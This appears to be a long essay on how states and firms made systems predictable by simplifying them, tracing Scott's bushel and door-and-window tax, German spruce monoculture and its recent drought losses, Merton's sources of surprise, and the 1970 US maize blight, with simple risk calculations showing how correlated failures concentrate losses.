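# Making the world predictable by simplifying and controlling it: the historical record and what it implies for AI

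## Basic ideas of legibility, control and prediction

Anyone who runs a large system, such as a tax service, a forest, a factory or a city, has to plan for future events. They can leave the system as it is and improve their forecasts by gathering more data and refining the model. Managers often change the system instead, until a crude model is good enough. For example, trains are easy to predict mainly because railway companies run them to a timetable.

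Historians, sociologists and engineers have described attempts to make the world predictable in different settings, and a few terms recur. Legibility is how well someone at a distance, such as an official or a manager, can read a system and count and compare its parts. Simplification means removing or ignoring differences in a system so that it fits a standard description. Control means acting on a system to keep its outcomes within a chosen range.

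### The tax office and the bushel

In France before the Revolution, a tax office that collected grain would have found it hard to predict how much it would receive the next year, because measures with the same name differed from place to place. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott, drawing on the historian Witold Kula, reports that a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Even when the size of the basket was settled, the amount of grain depended on how it was filled. People fought over whether to pour from shoulder height, which packs the grain, or from the waist, and over whether to level off the top. A lord who insisted on heaped bushels could raise his rents by 25 percent without changing the number of bushels due. Tax records could therefore list two villages at 1,000 bushels each when one had handed over a quarter more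 grain than the other.

A little notation helps. Suppose district *i* pays *n*ᵢ bushels and its bushel holds *b*ᵢ litres. The office's total intake in litres is then

T = Σ *b*ᵢ*n*ᵢ

The office is unsure of *n*ᵢ because of weather, pests and concealment. It is unsure of *b*ᵢ because of local custom.

The office could learn every *b*ᵢ by sending out clerks to measure the baskets and draw up a conversion table. French officials tried this, and Scott reports that the tables were soon out of date. This happened because custom fixed the number of bushels a peasant owed, so a lord who wanted more grain had a strong motive to enlarge the basket. Kula estimates that the bushel for the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. A table from 1674, still in use in 1716, would have understated the size of that bushel by a quarter. The office would have had to keep measuring indefinitely,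 while relying on local nobles and clergy who profited from its confusion.

The office can instead impose a single bushel, so that *b*ᵢ = *b* everywhere and T = *b* Σ *n*ᵢ. It then no longer has to predict local custom, although it is no better at forecasting. It still doesn't know the harvest, since standardizing the measure doesn't change how much grain a hailstorm destroys. To control *n*ᵢ as well, it would have to tell farmers what to plant, where, and with how much water, which is a far larger undertaking than distributing standard baskets.

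Imposing a measure also takes force, or at least persistence. After the Revolution, the French state could require metric units in courts, schools, deeds and contracts. It also ordered the confiscation of shops' measuring sticks marked in the *toise*, an old unit of length, but people marked the old units on their new metre sticks. As late as 1828, the metric system was used more in official business than in everyday life. But commoners had also wanted equal measures. They consistently asked for them in the grievance lists of 1789, because lords had used oversized baskets to collect more grain than they were owed.

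In practice, recording a system can change it. A surveyor who draws up a land register for tax purposes needs one owner for each plot. If the villagers share a plot by season, crop and family need, the surveyor has to record a simpler arrangement than the real one. If nobody enforces the register, it is merely inaccurate, but once courts enforce it, the simpler arrangement becomes the law. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, the third chapter of his book, Scott attributes this power to the people who use the map, not to the map itself.

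### Legibility as a precondition

Scott argues that states had to make their societies legible before they could tax them reliably, let alone plan for them. In his account, early modern states had only partial knowledge of their societies. He cites the historian James Collins, who found that no French community paid more than a third of its assessment for the *taille*, the main direct land tax. The crown made up the shortfall with forced loans, sales of offices and the billeting of soldiers on towns. Without common units, officials also could not compare grain prices between regions, so they tended to react late to food shortages, one of the greatest dangers a king could face.

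On Scott's reading, permanent surnames, population registers, land maps and standard weights all look like answers to the same problem of legibility. Scott opens with the German forest, which foresters replanted to resemble their own tables, because it most clearly shows the step from describing something to remaking it.

Scott illustrates what planners gain by this step with a case from the Andes, taken from the sociologist Jan Douwe van der Ploeg. An Andean potato grower picks or develops varieties to suit the altitude, slope and soil of the plot. A professional breeder starts from an ideal variety and asks the farmer to alter the plot to suit it, with fertilizer, irrigation and a fixed schedule. Written instructions work better the more uniform the fields are, so whoever can make the fields uniform can also write instructions that work, and the farmer's judgement matters less. In this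 case the uniformity did not last. The new potatoes needed many things to go right at once, and van der Ploeg found that they usually failed within three or four years.

### Mētis

Scott uses the Greek word mētis for practical, local knowledge that people gain from experience and find hard to write down. The Andean growers had this knowledge, and the seed packet lacked it. Harbour pilots have it too. A ship's captain may know more about navigation in general, but near port the captain hands the ship to a pilot who knows that harbour's sandbars, currents and traffic.

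Some of Scott's examples are stronger than others. He points out that a rice farmer's report of "between four and seven baskets" gives a listener more information about variability than a ten-year average of 5.6 baskets would. But officials can record a range as easily as an average, so this example concerns what they choose to record. The pilot's feel for a harbour is a stronger example because he could not write most of it down even if he tried.

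Mētis matters for prediction because formal plans depend on it without providing for it. In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow every regulation exactly, and output collapses. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, workers went back to the procedures the engineers had specified, knowing this would slow production and lower quality. Scott also cites a study of two East German factories in which the indispensable people were an improviser who kept old machines running and a trader who drove around the country bartering soap powder and champagne for spare parts. Neither job was on the official chart. A planner who tries to make such a factory's output more predictable by removing everything irregular may well remove whatever was keeping the output steady.

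Scott's explanation of why schemes fail rests mostly on case histories, and it gives no way to measure how much informal knowledge a given system needs. A routine office probably needs less than a farm. Scott agrees that fixed routines can be very efficient where a task stays repetitive and stable.

### Four conditions for disaster

Scott has a separate explanation for why some schemes became catastrophes. He thinks that four things combine in the worst cases, such as forced collectivization in the Soviet Union and the Great Leap Forward in China:

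- the administrative ordering of nature and society, meaning registers, maps, standard units and the rest;
- high modernism, his name for a strong confidence that experts can redesign society and nature on scientific principles;
- an authoritarian state that is willing to use coercion to carry out the design;
- a civil society too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or colonial rule.

The ordering makes large-scale redesign possible, the ideology makes people want it, the state supplies the force, and nobody is in a position to stop it. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott counts only three conditions because he treats the ambition to order society and high modernism as the same thing. The list of four seems more useful, since many governments have kept land registers without wanting to redesign society.

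He says that all four are necessary for a "full-fledged disaster". Studying disasters closely is a reasonable way to find out what they share, but it can't show how often the four conditions occur together without a disaster following. The word "full-fledged" also leaves some room to dismiss cases that don't fit. And the list is about the scale of human harm, so it doesn't explain why a simplified design stops working in the first place, since a forest or a wheat field can fail where there is no dictator.

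Scott rejects the view, held by some readers, that he is an enemy of planning or of the state. He writes that he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against bureaucratic planning or even against high modernism, which he thinks could spur reform where planners had to bargain with organized citizens. Public health, social security and equality before the law all rest on the kind of simplification he describes. He also does not romanticize what came before. Local knowledge often served local bullies, as the story of the bushel shows.

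Scott argues that large firms standardize as eagerly as states do, except that for firms "simplification must pay", so he does not offer the market as the cure. In his example, contract chicken farming, the company supplies the chicks and prescribes the building, the feed and the timetable, so that one inspector with a checklist can cover a hundred farms. The farmer pays for the building and bears the risk that the company will not renew the contract. The need to make a profit eliminates some bad schemes, but perhaps fewer than one would hope, since Scott notes that harms that don't appear in a firm's accounts, such as pollution or lost biodiversity, can build up long before an activity becomes unprofitable.

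### Merton's five sources of surprise

Six decades before Scott, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked more generally why deliberate actions so often have effects that nobody expected. His paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) covers individuals as well as governments, and lists five sources of such effects.

Ignorance is the most obvious cause. According to Scott, tsarist officials in the First World War requisitioned grain and animals without knowing how much they could reasonably take, so they ruined some farmers while others managed to hoard. Merton did not think that acting in ignorance is always foolish, because finding things out takes time and effort that people could use for other things.

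Error is different because people do have beliefs about the situation, but those beliefs are wrong. Merton's main example is habit, where people assume that what worked before will work again. A clerk who still trusts the 1674 conversion table in 1716 makes this mistake.

Another source of unanticipated effects is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the immediate result so much that he doesn't consider any other effects. Merton's example is Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only his own best return and ends up serving the public without intending to. The example also supports Merton's earlier point that an unanticipated effect need not be undesirable.

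People can also fail to consider the consequences of an action because their basic values tell them it is right in itself. Merton took his example from Max Weber's account of Protestantism. Believers worked hard and lived frugally as a religious duty. This made them rich, and their wealth then weakened their frugality.

The last source is prediction itself. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and that workers would grow poorer. Socialists spread the message, workers organized and bargained collectively, and so, Merton suggested, the prediction helped to slow both trends. In astronomy, by contrast, predicting a comet's return does not change its date. A later form of Merton's idea is the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that a statistical relation found under one policy may break when the policy changes because people adapt.

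Merton's list classifies and illustrates kinds of surprise, but it can't be used to predict which kind will occur. It does help show what control can and can't do for the tax office. With a standard bushel, the office knows how much a bushel holds. But it can still make errors elsewhere, its officials can still look only at this year's revenue, and taxpayers now have a fixed rule to work around. Scott makes the related point that taxpayers, unlike trees, can flee, evade or revolt.

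### What to ask of each case

We can compare cases as different as a forest and a warehouse by asking what the managers of each simplified, what became predictable and for how long, who bore the burden, and what, if anything, ended the predictability.

France's door-and-window tax shows why all of these questions are worth asking. Under the Directory, the government of the late 1790s, officials used the number of doors and windows in a house to estimate its size, so an assessor could count them from the street instead of going inside to measure. Peasants began to build and renovate houses with as few openings as possible. The state could make up the lost revenue by charging more per opening, so the tax could still bring in as much money. But the peasants lived in dark, airless rooms, and Scott says the damage to rural health lasted for more than a century. Despite this harm, by his account,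 the tax stayed in force until the state abolished it in 1917.

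## German scientific forestry and the spruce monoculture

Scientific forestry means managing a forest by measurement and calculation so that it gives a steady supply of wood. It developed between about 1765 and 1800, mainly in Prussia and Saxony, as a branch of cameral science, an attempt to manage a kingdom's finances systematically. A forest should be a good candidate for planners who want to make something predictable by simplifying it, because trees can't evade measurement as people can.

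### Counting the trees

Officials wanted to know how much wood they could sell each year without running out. Under the older method, foresters divided the forest into plots of roughly equal size, one for each year a tree needs to grow, and cut one plot a year. With an 80-year cycle, they would cut 100 hectares of an 8,000-hectare forest each year. But plots of equal size held different amounts of wood, which the method didn't account for. The most valuable large trees were unevenly distributed, the maps were poor, and foresters measured cut wood only roughly, so one year's income was a bad guide to the next.

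This mattered more in the late eighteenth century, when officials noticed a growing shortage of wood. Heavy felling had degraded many old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden, and regrowth was disappointing. Officials feared that revenue would fall and that peasants short of firewood would poach it on a large scale. According to Scott, states sponsored competitions to design more efficient woodstoves.

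Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more precise count. He surveyed a sample plot, and several assistants walked across it side by side, carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size class of tree. They had learned to recognize the classes and marked every tree with a nail of the right colour. An assistant who set out with 200 red nails and came back with 140 had marked 60 trees of the red class.

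Beckmann's method gave numbers of trees, but the treasury needed volumes of wood. Mathematicians supplied these with the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree. They started from the volume of a cone, which is π*d*²*h*/12 for a base of diameter *d* and a height *h*, and worked out how much saleable wood a typical tree of each size class contained. Foresters then checked the results against real trees. Suppose the sample plot has area *a* in a forest of area *A*, the assistants count *n*ₖ trees in class *k*, and the standard tree of that class holds *v*ₖ cubic metres. The estimate for the whole forest is

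V = (*A*/*a*) Σ *n*ₖ*v*ₖ

Multiplying each *v*ₖ by a price turns this into an estimate of revenue. The estimate is good only if the sample plot resembles the rest of the forest and the trees in each class resemble that class's standard tree. In an old mixed forest, neither condition held very well.

Later tables also sorted trees by age, assuming normal growth. A forester could then use them to forecast how much wood a stand would hold in twenty years, as well as to estimate how much it held now.

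### Planting to match the tables

Foresters then began to remake the forest to fit their description of it. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. In such a stand, nearly all the trees resemble the standard tree, or Normalbaum. The historian Henry Lowood, whom Scott quotes, writes that these forests turned the Normalbaum "from abstraction to reality". Almost any sample plot could now represent the whole stand, and even the old assumption that equal areas give equal amounts of wood became roughly true.

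Uniform stands made the volume of wood easier to predict. They also made labour easier to plan, because inexperienced crews could do the work by following a few written rules. Logs of similar length and width sold as a standard product. Foresters could also test a fertilizer or a weeding routine more easily, since the trees in a stand no longer differed much in species or age.

Norway spruce became the main commercial tree because it was hardy, grew fast and sold well. Foresters at first saw it as a way to restore overused mixed forests, but the first harvest was so profitable that few tried to bring the mixed forest back. Peasants lost the grazing, food, medicines and raw materials that the old forest had provided, although many kept grazing animals and taking firewood. This continued use, along with storms, fires and insects, kept every real forest from matching the foresters' plan exactly.

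The scheme did what its designers wanted for about one rotation, the time from planting to harvest, which Scott puts at around 80 years. The new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and raised the return on forest land. Other countries copied the method. Gifford Pinchot, an early head of the United States forest service, trained at a French school with a German-style curriculum, and the British hired a German to manage the forests of India and Burma. Because a rotation took so long, few of the foresters who planted the first spruce stands can have lived to see how the second ones grew.

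### The second generation

Scott's evidence for the failure comes from Richard Plochmann, who wrote that many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation and much worse in the second. Plochmann put the production loss at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. A forester who planned from first-generation growth would have expected 25 to 43 percent more wood than the later stands produced. In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann calls the loss a well-known fact and gives no measurements, so the figure is best read as an expert's summary.

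One proposed explanation is that the first spruce stands used nutrients that the old forest had built up in the soil over a long time. Foresters removed the dead trees and fallen branches that would have rotted and replenished the soil, which also drove out many of the insects, birds and mammals that help build it. On this account, the first rotation grew unusually well because of the stored nutrients, and foresters who took it as normal were wrong to expect that growth to continue.

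Pests are another explanation. In a pure stand, an insect that specializes in spruce finds its next host right beside the last one, whereas in a mixed forest it has to get past trees it can't use. Similarly, a storm that fells tall old trees of one species usually spares smaller trees and other species, but it can bring down a whole stand at once if every tree is the same height.

These explanations differ in what they imply for prediction. Exhausted soil lowers average growth, and a forester can revise a table to allow for that. Pests and storms may do little harm in most years and then destroy a whole stand. Suppose each of *N* trees has a probability *p* of dying in a given year, and the correlation between the deaths of any two trees is ρ. The variance of the share that dies is

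Var = *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]/*N*

If the trees' deaths are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero, and the variance in the share lost each year shrinks towards zero as the forest grows. If ρ is above zero, the variance never falls below ρ*p*(1 − *p*), however many trees there are. Suppose each tree's chance of dying in a given year, *p*, is 1 percent. A large forest of independent trees then loses close to 1 percent each year. If the trees all live or die together, the average loss is the same, but the forest loses nothing in most years and everything in about one year in a hundred. Planting trees of one species and age makes their growth more alike, but probably makes their deaths more correlated too.

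German foresters noticed many of these problems and invented what they called forest hygiene. They put up nest boxes to replace hollow trees, reintroduced several species of spider, and raised ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after. Scott points out that they still grew only a single species of conifer, and he describes the results as mixed.

### Faster growth since 1960

Long-term measurements do not show a general decline in the growth of pure spruce stands. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (2014), Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues used 36 spruce plots and 22 beech plots in experiments that foresters began around 1872. The plots are all pure, even-aged stands, the kind of forest Scott has in mind. The team estimated that a 75-year-old spruce stand added wood 10 percent faster in 2000 than one of the same age did in 1960. For beech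 the increase was 30 percent.

They attribute the change mainly to rising temperatures and longer growing seasons, and partly to nitrogen deposited from the air. Germany warmed by 1.0 °C over the twentieth century. At the weather stations they used, the growing season lengthened by 22 days in 110 years. Nitrogen deposition in Central Europe rose from about 2.5 kilograms per hectare a year in 1900 to more than 9 kilograms in the early 2000s. Their growth model reproduced the faster growth only when they included changes in the air as well as in the climate.

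This is a problem for Scott's account. Some of the plots carried successive stands on the same ground, and if pure spruce always exhausted its soil, the damage should have shown there. But warmth and airborne nitrogen could have masked a loss of fertility, and the study has no mixed stands on similar soil for comparison. The figures also cover only 1960 to 2000, so they can't show what happened to a second generation planted in the nineteenth century. The team left out plots damaged by storms or bark beetles, which makes sense in a study of growth but means the results have no bearing on the risk of pests and windthrow. Plochmann may well have been right about many stands, but his figure looks unreliable as a general rule for pure spruce.

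The faster growth also made the standard yield tables inaccurate. After 1960, growth rates and standing volumes on the plots exceeded the tables' range by 50 to 100 percent, so a forester who relied on the tables would have badly underestimated both. The tables' accuracy depended not only on the species, age and spacing of the trees, which foresters had fixed, but also on the temperature and the air, which they had not.

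The acceleration may since have stopped, at least in some places. *Long-Term Growth Trends of 18 Native and Non-Native Tree Species* (Engel, Hagemann and Schröder, 2025) examined height growth on 1,765 experimental plots in Brandenburg, a dry, sandy state in the north-east. Growth declined in 16 of the 18 species between 2000 and 2020, and the researchers think more frequent drought was probably the cause.

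Scott also writes that the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, entered German to describe the worst cases of failing monoculture. He seems to have conflated two episodes. Germans mostly associate the word with the 1980s, when many feared that air pollution was killing their forests, and the debate was more about acid rain than about planting. Pretzsch and colleagues, who date the acid rain to between 1970 and 1990, suggest that it affected only limited areas of the highlands and rarely reached lowland forests like their plots. The alarm of the 1980s is therefore poor evidence that monoculture caused a collapse, though Plochmann's estimate doesn't depend on it.

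### Foresters who objected

Foresters were arguing about monoculture well before ecologists had terms for it. Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, cites Hölzl (2010) on German foresters who were already warning of disease and poor soil in the 1880s. If the earliest planted stands date from around 1800, the foresters gave these warnings at about the end of the first rotation, before a second generation had failed.

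Jönsson studies Henrik Hesselman, a Swedish forest scientist who became director of the country's institute of experimental forestry. Hesselman wanted the largest possible yields and had ties to the timber industry, but in 1922 he criticized what he called mathematical forest management for growing lifeless, unprofitable stands with trees lined up like soldiers. He preferred to base management on the soil of each site. He recommended mixing beech with conifers because beech leaves improved the humus, and he called pure fir plantations on old beech land in southern Sweden "abominations". On northern soils, however, he recommended clearcutting because he thought sunlight would stimulate bacteria to release nitrogen.

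Jönsson concludes that historians, including Scott, have told the story mainly through the foresters who favoured uniformity. One Swede writing more than a century after Beckmann can't show what most German foresters believed. Still, the debate makes it harder to blame the monoculture on ignorance. In Merton's terms, the cause looks more like the pull of an immediate return, since the first spruce harvest had paid so well. Foresters also kept planting spruce long after the warnings. Clean Energy Wire's *Drought significantly increased damaged forest areas in central Germany* reports that researchers found the recent damage especially heavy in uplands where foresters had planted spruce after 1945.

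### Drought and bark beetles since 2018

A major storm struck Germany in early 2018, and severe drought followed over the next three years. A healthy spruce defends itself against bark beetles with resin, but drought weakens that defence. The beetles then breed quickly in the weakened trees and can kill an entire stand within a few growing seasons.

*Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* (Riedel, 2024) reports that the volume of standing spruce in Germany fell by 220 million cubic metres, or 18.2 percent, between 2017 and 2022. The inventory is based on measurements of more than 520,000 trees at almost 80,000 points. The area covered by spruce shrank by 460,000 hectares between 2012 and 2022, and pine overtook it as the country's most common tree. Growth across all species was about 20 percent lower than in the 2012 inventory, which Riedel attributes to the spruce losses, the ageing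 of the forest and the drought. In the Harz mountains, 76 percent of conifers were severely damaged in 2022, compared with 8 percent in 2017, according to researchers cited by Clean Energy Wire.

The emergency felling has since slowed. Foresters cut 38.7 million cubic metres of damaged timber in 2023, more than half of that year's harvest, according to the federal statistics office's *Weniger Schadholz aufgrund von Waldschäden* (Destatis, 2024). The office's figure fell to 27.3 million in 2024 and 12.7 million in 2025, according to osna.fm's *German Timber Harvest Drops Significantly, Led by Sharp Decline in Damage Wood*. EUWID's *BMLEH shows damaged wood below 10m m³ in 2025* (2026) reports a lower 2025 total, just under 10 million, from the agriculture ministry's own survey. Timber-Online's *Logging down by 3.9 million m³* (2026) describes both the total harvest and the damaged volume as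 comparable to the levels before 2018.

The living trees have not recovered to the same extent. Each year surveyors estimate how much foliage is missing from the crowns of sample trees. In 2025, according to the newspaper junge Welt, 21 percent of trees had full crowns, down from around 40 percent when the survey began in the 1980s. More than a third have had clearly thinned crowns since 2019. Spruce looked slightly better in the 2024 survey, but the Thünen Institute (2025), the federal forestry research body, attributes the improvement to dead trees dropping out of the sample.

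### Uniformity or drought

Drought harmed other species as well as spruce. In the 2024 survey, the Thünen Institute found clearly thinned crowns on 51 percent of oaks, which it blamed on leaf-eating insects, beetles, mildew and a late frost. In *WZE-Ergebnisse für alle Baumarten*, Klinck and Paar (2025) found high shares of severely damaged trees among spruce, oak and beech in Saxony-Anhalt. *Waldzustandsbericht NRW 2025* (Ministerium für Landwirtschaft und Verbraucherschutz Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2026) describes beech in North Rhine-Westphalia as recovering, but oak and pine as still badly damaged.

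But the species differ greatly in how much forest has disappeared. Wegler, Thonfeld and colleagues mapped canopy loss from satellite images in *Tree species–specific forest canopy cover loss in Germany (2018–2024)*, published in 2026. Spruce forests lost 18.6 percent of their area, pine forests 7.4 percent, and beech and oak forests about 1 percent each. These figures include planned felling, which may account for most of the loss in pine. They also miss scattered deaths of single trees, which are common in broadleaf forests, so the true gap between spruce and beech is probably smaller. It is unlikely to disappear, since in a study of central Germany that they cite, about half of the spruce trees and about 7 percent of the beeches died in the 2018–2019 drought.

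This gap is between spruce and beech, not between pure and mixed stands, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to uniformity. Much of Germany's spruce grows outside the climate that suits it, and a badly placed tree can die in a mixed stand too. Losses also varied by region. Spruce forests lost 77 percent of their area in Saxony-Anhalt but only 7 percent in Bavaria, the state with the largest share of spruce. In the 2022 inventory, pine forests were less mixed than spruce forests, yet they lost less. That comparison is slightly skewed, because by 2022 beetles had already removed many of the purest spruce stands.

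Some evidence suggests that mixing species helps in itself. Wegler and colleagues describe a study of 520 mature beeches in southern Germany, which found that mixed stands softened the effects of the drought. *Einordnung wichtiger Ergebnisse der Bundeswaldinventur 2022 in Bezug auf waldpolitische Handlungsfelder* (Bauhus, Dieter and colleagues, 2024), written by advisers to the federal government on forest policy, attributes the fall in conifer forest to the loss of pure spruce stands, mainly to bark beetles during and after the drought. Most likely, drought weakened trees of every kind, spruce suffered most because so much of it stood in the wrong place, and pure stands then let the beetles move from tree to tree. How much each factor contributed is still uncertain. The satellite maps can't settle this, because they assign each patch of forest to one dominant species and would not show other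 trees growing among the spruce.

Germany's forest is becoming more varied, partly because state forest agencies are removing spruce from unsuitable sites and partly because the beetles have killed spruce stands. The area of forest dominated by broadleaf trees grew by 9.9 percent between 2012 and 2022. Riedel reports that 79 percent of the forest is now mixed, up from 76 percent. But Wegler and colleagues explain that a stand counts as mixed if other species make up a tenth of its basal area, the total cross-section of its trunks, so a stand that is 90 percent spruce can qualify.

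A more varied forest is also harder to plan around. More than 90 percent of the wood German industry processes comes from conifers. Most sawmills are set up for conifer trunks between 20 and 40 centimetres thick, but the remaining stock is shifting towards thicker trees. Bauhus and colleagues expect shortages in the regions that lost most of their spruce. In regions that still have plenty, they expect too much wood to reach the market at once if there is another drought or storm.

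## The 1970 US maize blight and genetic uniformity in crops

Foresters needed about eighty years to learn how a second generation of spruce would grow, but US seed companies can change most of the national maize crop within a few years because farmers buy new seed every spring. By 1970, the companies had bred a single trait into most of the crop to save labour, and a fungus that had rarely mattered before spread through it in one summer.

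### Hybrid seed and the tassel problem

Maize plants have male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears lower down. Wind carries pollen between plants, so each plant in a traditional field differs genetically from its neighbours. Early in the twentieth century, breeders learned to make maize uniform. They fertilized plants with their own pollen for several generations to produce inbred lines that bred true. These lines were weak, but crossing two of them could give vigorous, high-yielding plants. The plants from such a cross are also genetically identical to one another, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). Uniform plants suit machines and food-processing companies, and they let a farmer predict roughly how a whole field will grow from how one plant grows.

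Making the seed took a lot of work. Growers planted the two parents in neighbouring rows and pulled the tassels off one before it shed pollen, so that only the other could pollinate it. Jones and Mangelsdorf, in *The Production of Hybrid Corn Seed Without Detasseling* (1951), cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans pulled tassels on the busiest day of the season. One company hired more than 20,000 people for the job. If it rained, or if too few workers turned up, some plants pollinated themselves and the quality of the seed fell.

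The two plant breeders had been looking for an alternative for more than thirty years. Jones tried to sort crossed seeds from self-pollinated ones by weight, but the difference was too small. A machine with an electric eye could sort them by colour, but it missorted seeds that arrived the wrong way up. Chemicals that stopped the tassel from shedding pollen also injured the leaves. Heating the seedlings made many plants sterile but cut their yield.

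The method that worked used plants that could not make pollen. Mangelsdorf had found some in Texas, and the cause lay in their cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Cytoplasm contains the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have a few genes of their own. *The Genetics, Pathology, and Molecular Biology of T-Cytoplasm Male Sterility in Maize* (1999) explains that in plants with Texas cytoplasm, or T cytoplasm, a layer of cells that feeds the developing pollen breaks down too early.

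A maize seed gets chromosomes from both parents but cytoplasm only from its mother. To make an inbred line sterile, a breeder therefore pollinated a Texas plant with that line, then did the same to the offspring for several generations. Each cross halves the expected share of chromosomal genes from the Texas plant, which falls to 1.6 percent after six crosses, while the cytoplasm still comes entirely from that plant. The resulting plants were nearly the same as the original inbred line but produced no pollen. Some other lines carried genes that restored pollen production, so breeders could use one of these as the father and the farmer's crop would still set grain.

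### How one trait came to be in most of the crop

Breeders could convert any line this way, and they converted many. According to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns 2017), more than 85 percent of hybrids had T cytoplasm by 1970.

A list of varieties would not have revealed this, because the records followed pedigrees, and those differed. A 1972 survey of genetic vulnerability in major crops by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, counted 197 publicly released inbred lines of maize. Six of them were used in hybrids on at least 71 percent of the maize land in 1969. That is already a narrow base, but even a grower who had avoided all six lines could easily have planted T cytoplasm. As AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recalls, the plant pathologist Art Hooker pointed out in spring 1970 that the hybrids varied in their inbred parents but hardly at all in their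 cytoplasm.

The fungus *Bipolaris maydis* causes southern corn leaf blight, which had seldom done much economic damage in the United States. But a new strain, race T, produced a toxin to which maize with T cytoplasm was highly sensitive. In *Mutation to male fertility and toxin insensitivity in Texas (T)-cytoplasm maize*, Wise, Pring and Gengenbach (1987) examined mutants they had derived from tissue cultures of this maize. The mutants produced pollen again and no longer reacted to the toxin, and both changes accompanied damage to the same stretch of mitochondrial DNA. The gene that caused the labour-saving male sterility therefore probably also caused the sensitivity to the toxin, so breeders could not easily have kept one effect and removed the other.

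Several warnings preceded the 1970 blight. Scientists found the new race in the Philippines in 1961. In Wisconsin, a different disease, yellow leaf blight, struck rows of maize with T cytoplasm but largely spared the normal rows beside them (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn*, 2025). In 1968, an ear rot appeared on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa, and scientists took it for a mixture of two familiar diseases (Doyle, *Altered Harvest*, 1985).

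Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, see the epidemic as an unlucky side effect of a useful technique, not the breeders' blunder of the usual story. This seems fair to the breeders of the 1950s, who could not have known what the gene did. It is less convincing for the late 1960s, when at least one other disease had already hit plants with the same cytoplasm especially hard. By then, though, if only one company had gone back to detasseling, it would have had to pay for workers its competitors didn't need.

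### The summer of 1970

The blight spread north from Florida and had reached Minnesota, Wisconsin and Kansas by September. Doyle's popular book, which is critical of the seed industry, dates the start of the spread to May. On 1 August the US Department of Agriculture still forecast a record crop. Its forecasters had years of harvest records for hybrid maize, but in none of those years had there been a disease to which most of the crop was susceptible.

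Estimates of the damage differ. Bruns gives a loss of 15 percent of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. Balint-Kurti and Pataky give about 16 percent, or some $8 billion in current money. AgWeb's figure of 25 percent is well above both. Pataky (2020) reports that the average yield fell 16 percent from 1969 to 1970 and blames the blight for most, but not all, of the fall. The 1969 crop was worth $5.2 billion, so 15 percent of it would be $780 million. Bruns's dollar figure may be higher because maize prices rose in late summer as the epidemic spread. Farmers whose fields escaped the blight therefore sold at a better price, while those with blighted fields had less to sell.

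Some readers have doubted that the epidemic was a disaster. The Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) discusses a challenge from a commenter who had shown maize researchers about seventy years of annual changes in US yields with the dates removed. None of them could pick out 1970. The blogger repeated the test and agreed that the year did not look extraordinary, though he still blamed genetic uniformity for the epidemic. Bad weather can evidently cut the national harvest by a similar amount. But a national average combines ruined farms with untouched ones, and we cannot infer from a 16 percent loss how bad the epidemic could have been in a summer that suited the fungus better.

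### Why the repair was quick

The epidemic lasted one season. Hooker and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, David Smith and Sung Lim, traced the susceptibility to Texas (T) cytoplasm, and Pataky says that plant pathologists had finished the decisive experiments while the blight was still spreading. Seed companies went back to detasseling in 1971. By 1972, after one cycle of seed production, normal cytoplasm had replaced T cytoplasm and the average yield was 10 percent higher than in any earlier year.

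The companies could switch so fast because the replacement for the susceptible crop was already in the breeders' fields. A sterile plant makes no pollen, so each sterile line needed a fertile copy with normal cytoplasm to pollinate it every generation. The fertile copy had almost the same chromosomes and the same yield, so by switching to it the companies lost only the labour that sterility had saved.

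South African breeders withdrew T cytoplasm only after their own outbreak in 1974, four years after the American epidemic, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*.

### Ten fields

A small calculation shows how a shared weakness affects risk. Suppose two regions have ten fields each, and every field has a 10 percent chance of failing in any year. In the mixed region, the fields hold different varieties and fail independently, while in the uniform region they hold the same variety and either all survive or all fail.

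| | Mixed region | Uniform region |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of fields lost per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing none | 35% | 90% |
| Chance of losing five or more | 0.16% | 10% |
| Chance of losing all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

A region with genetically uniform crops has the same average loss as one with varied crops, but its losses are rare and large rather than frequent and small. The same is true of spruces that die together and AI models that make the same errors.

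Most of the time, the uniform region also looks safer. Its chance of going five years without losing a field is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, compared with 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent, for the mixed region. A planner who compared their last five harvests would probably choose the uniform region and feel that the evidence supported the choice.

Planting the uniform variety might even be the right choice. If it were also hardier, so that the yearly risk fell from 10 percent to 6, the region would lose 40 percent less on average. Whether that is worth a 6 percent chance of losing everything depends on how much worse it is to lose ten fields at once than to lose them one at a time. A country with full granaries or money to import food can get through a failed harvest at a large financial cost, but people who eat what they grow may starve.

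Real crops fall somewhere between the two regions. American maize fields in 1970 shared a cytoplasm, but they had different weather and the fungus reached them on different days, which is partly why the country lost about a sixth of its maize rather than most of it. The National Research Council notes that a shared weakness becomes dangerous when a susceptible variety covers a large area, the disease spreads easily and the weather favors it.

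### The Cavendish banana

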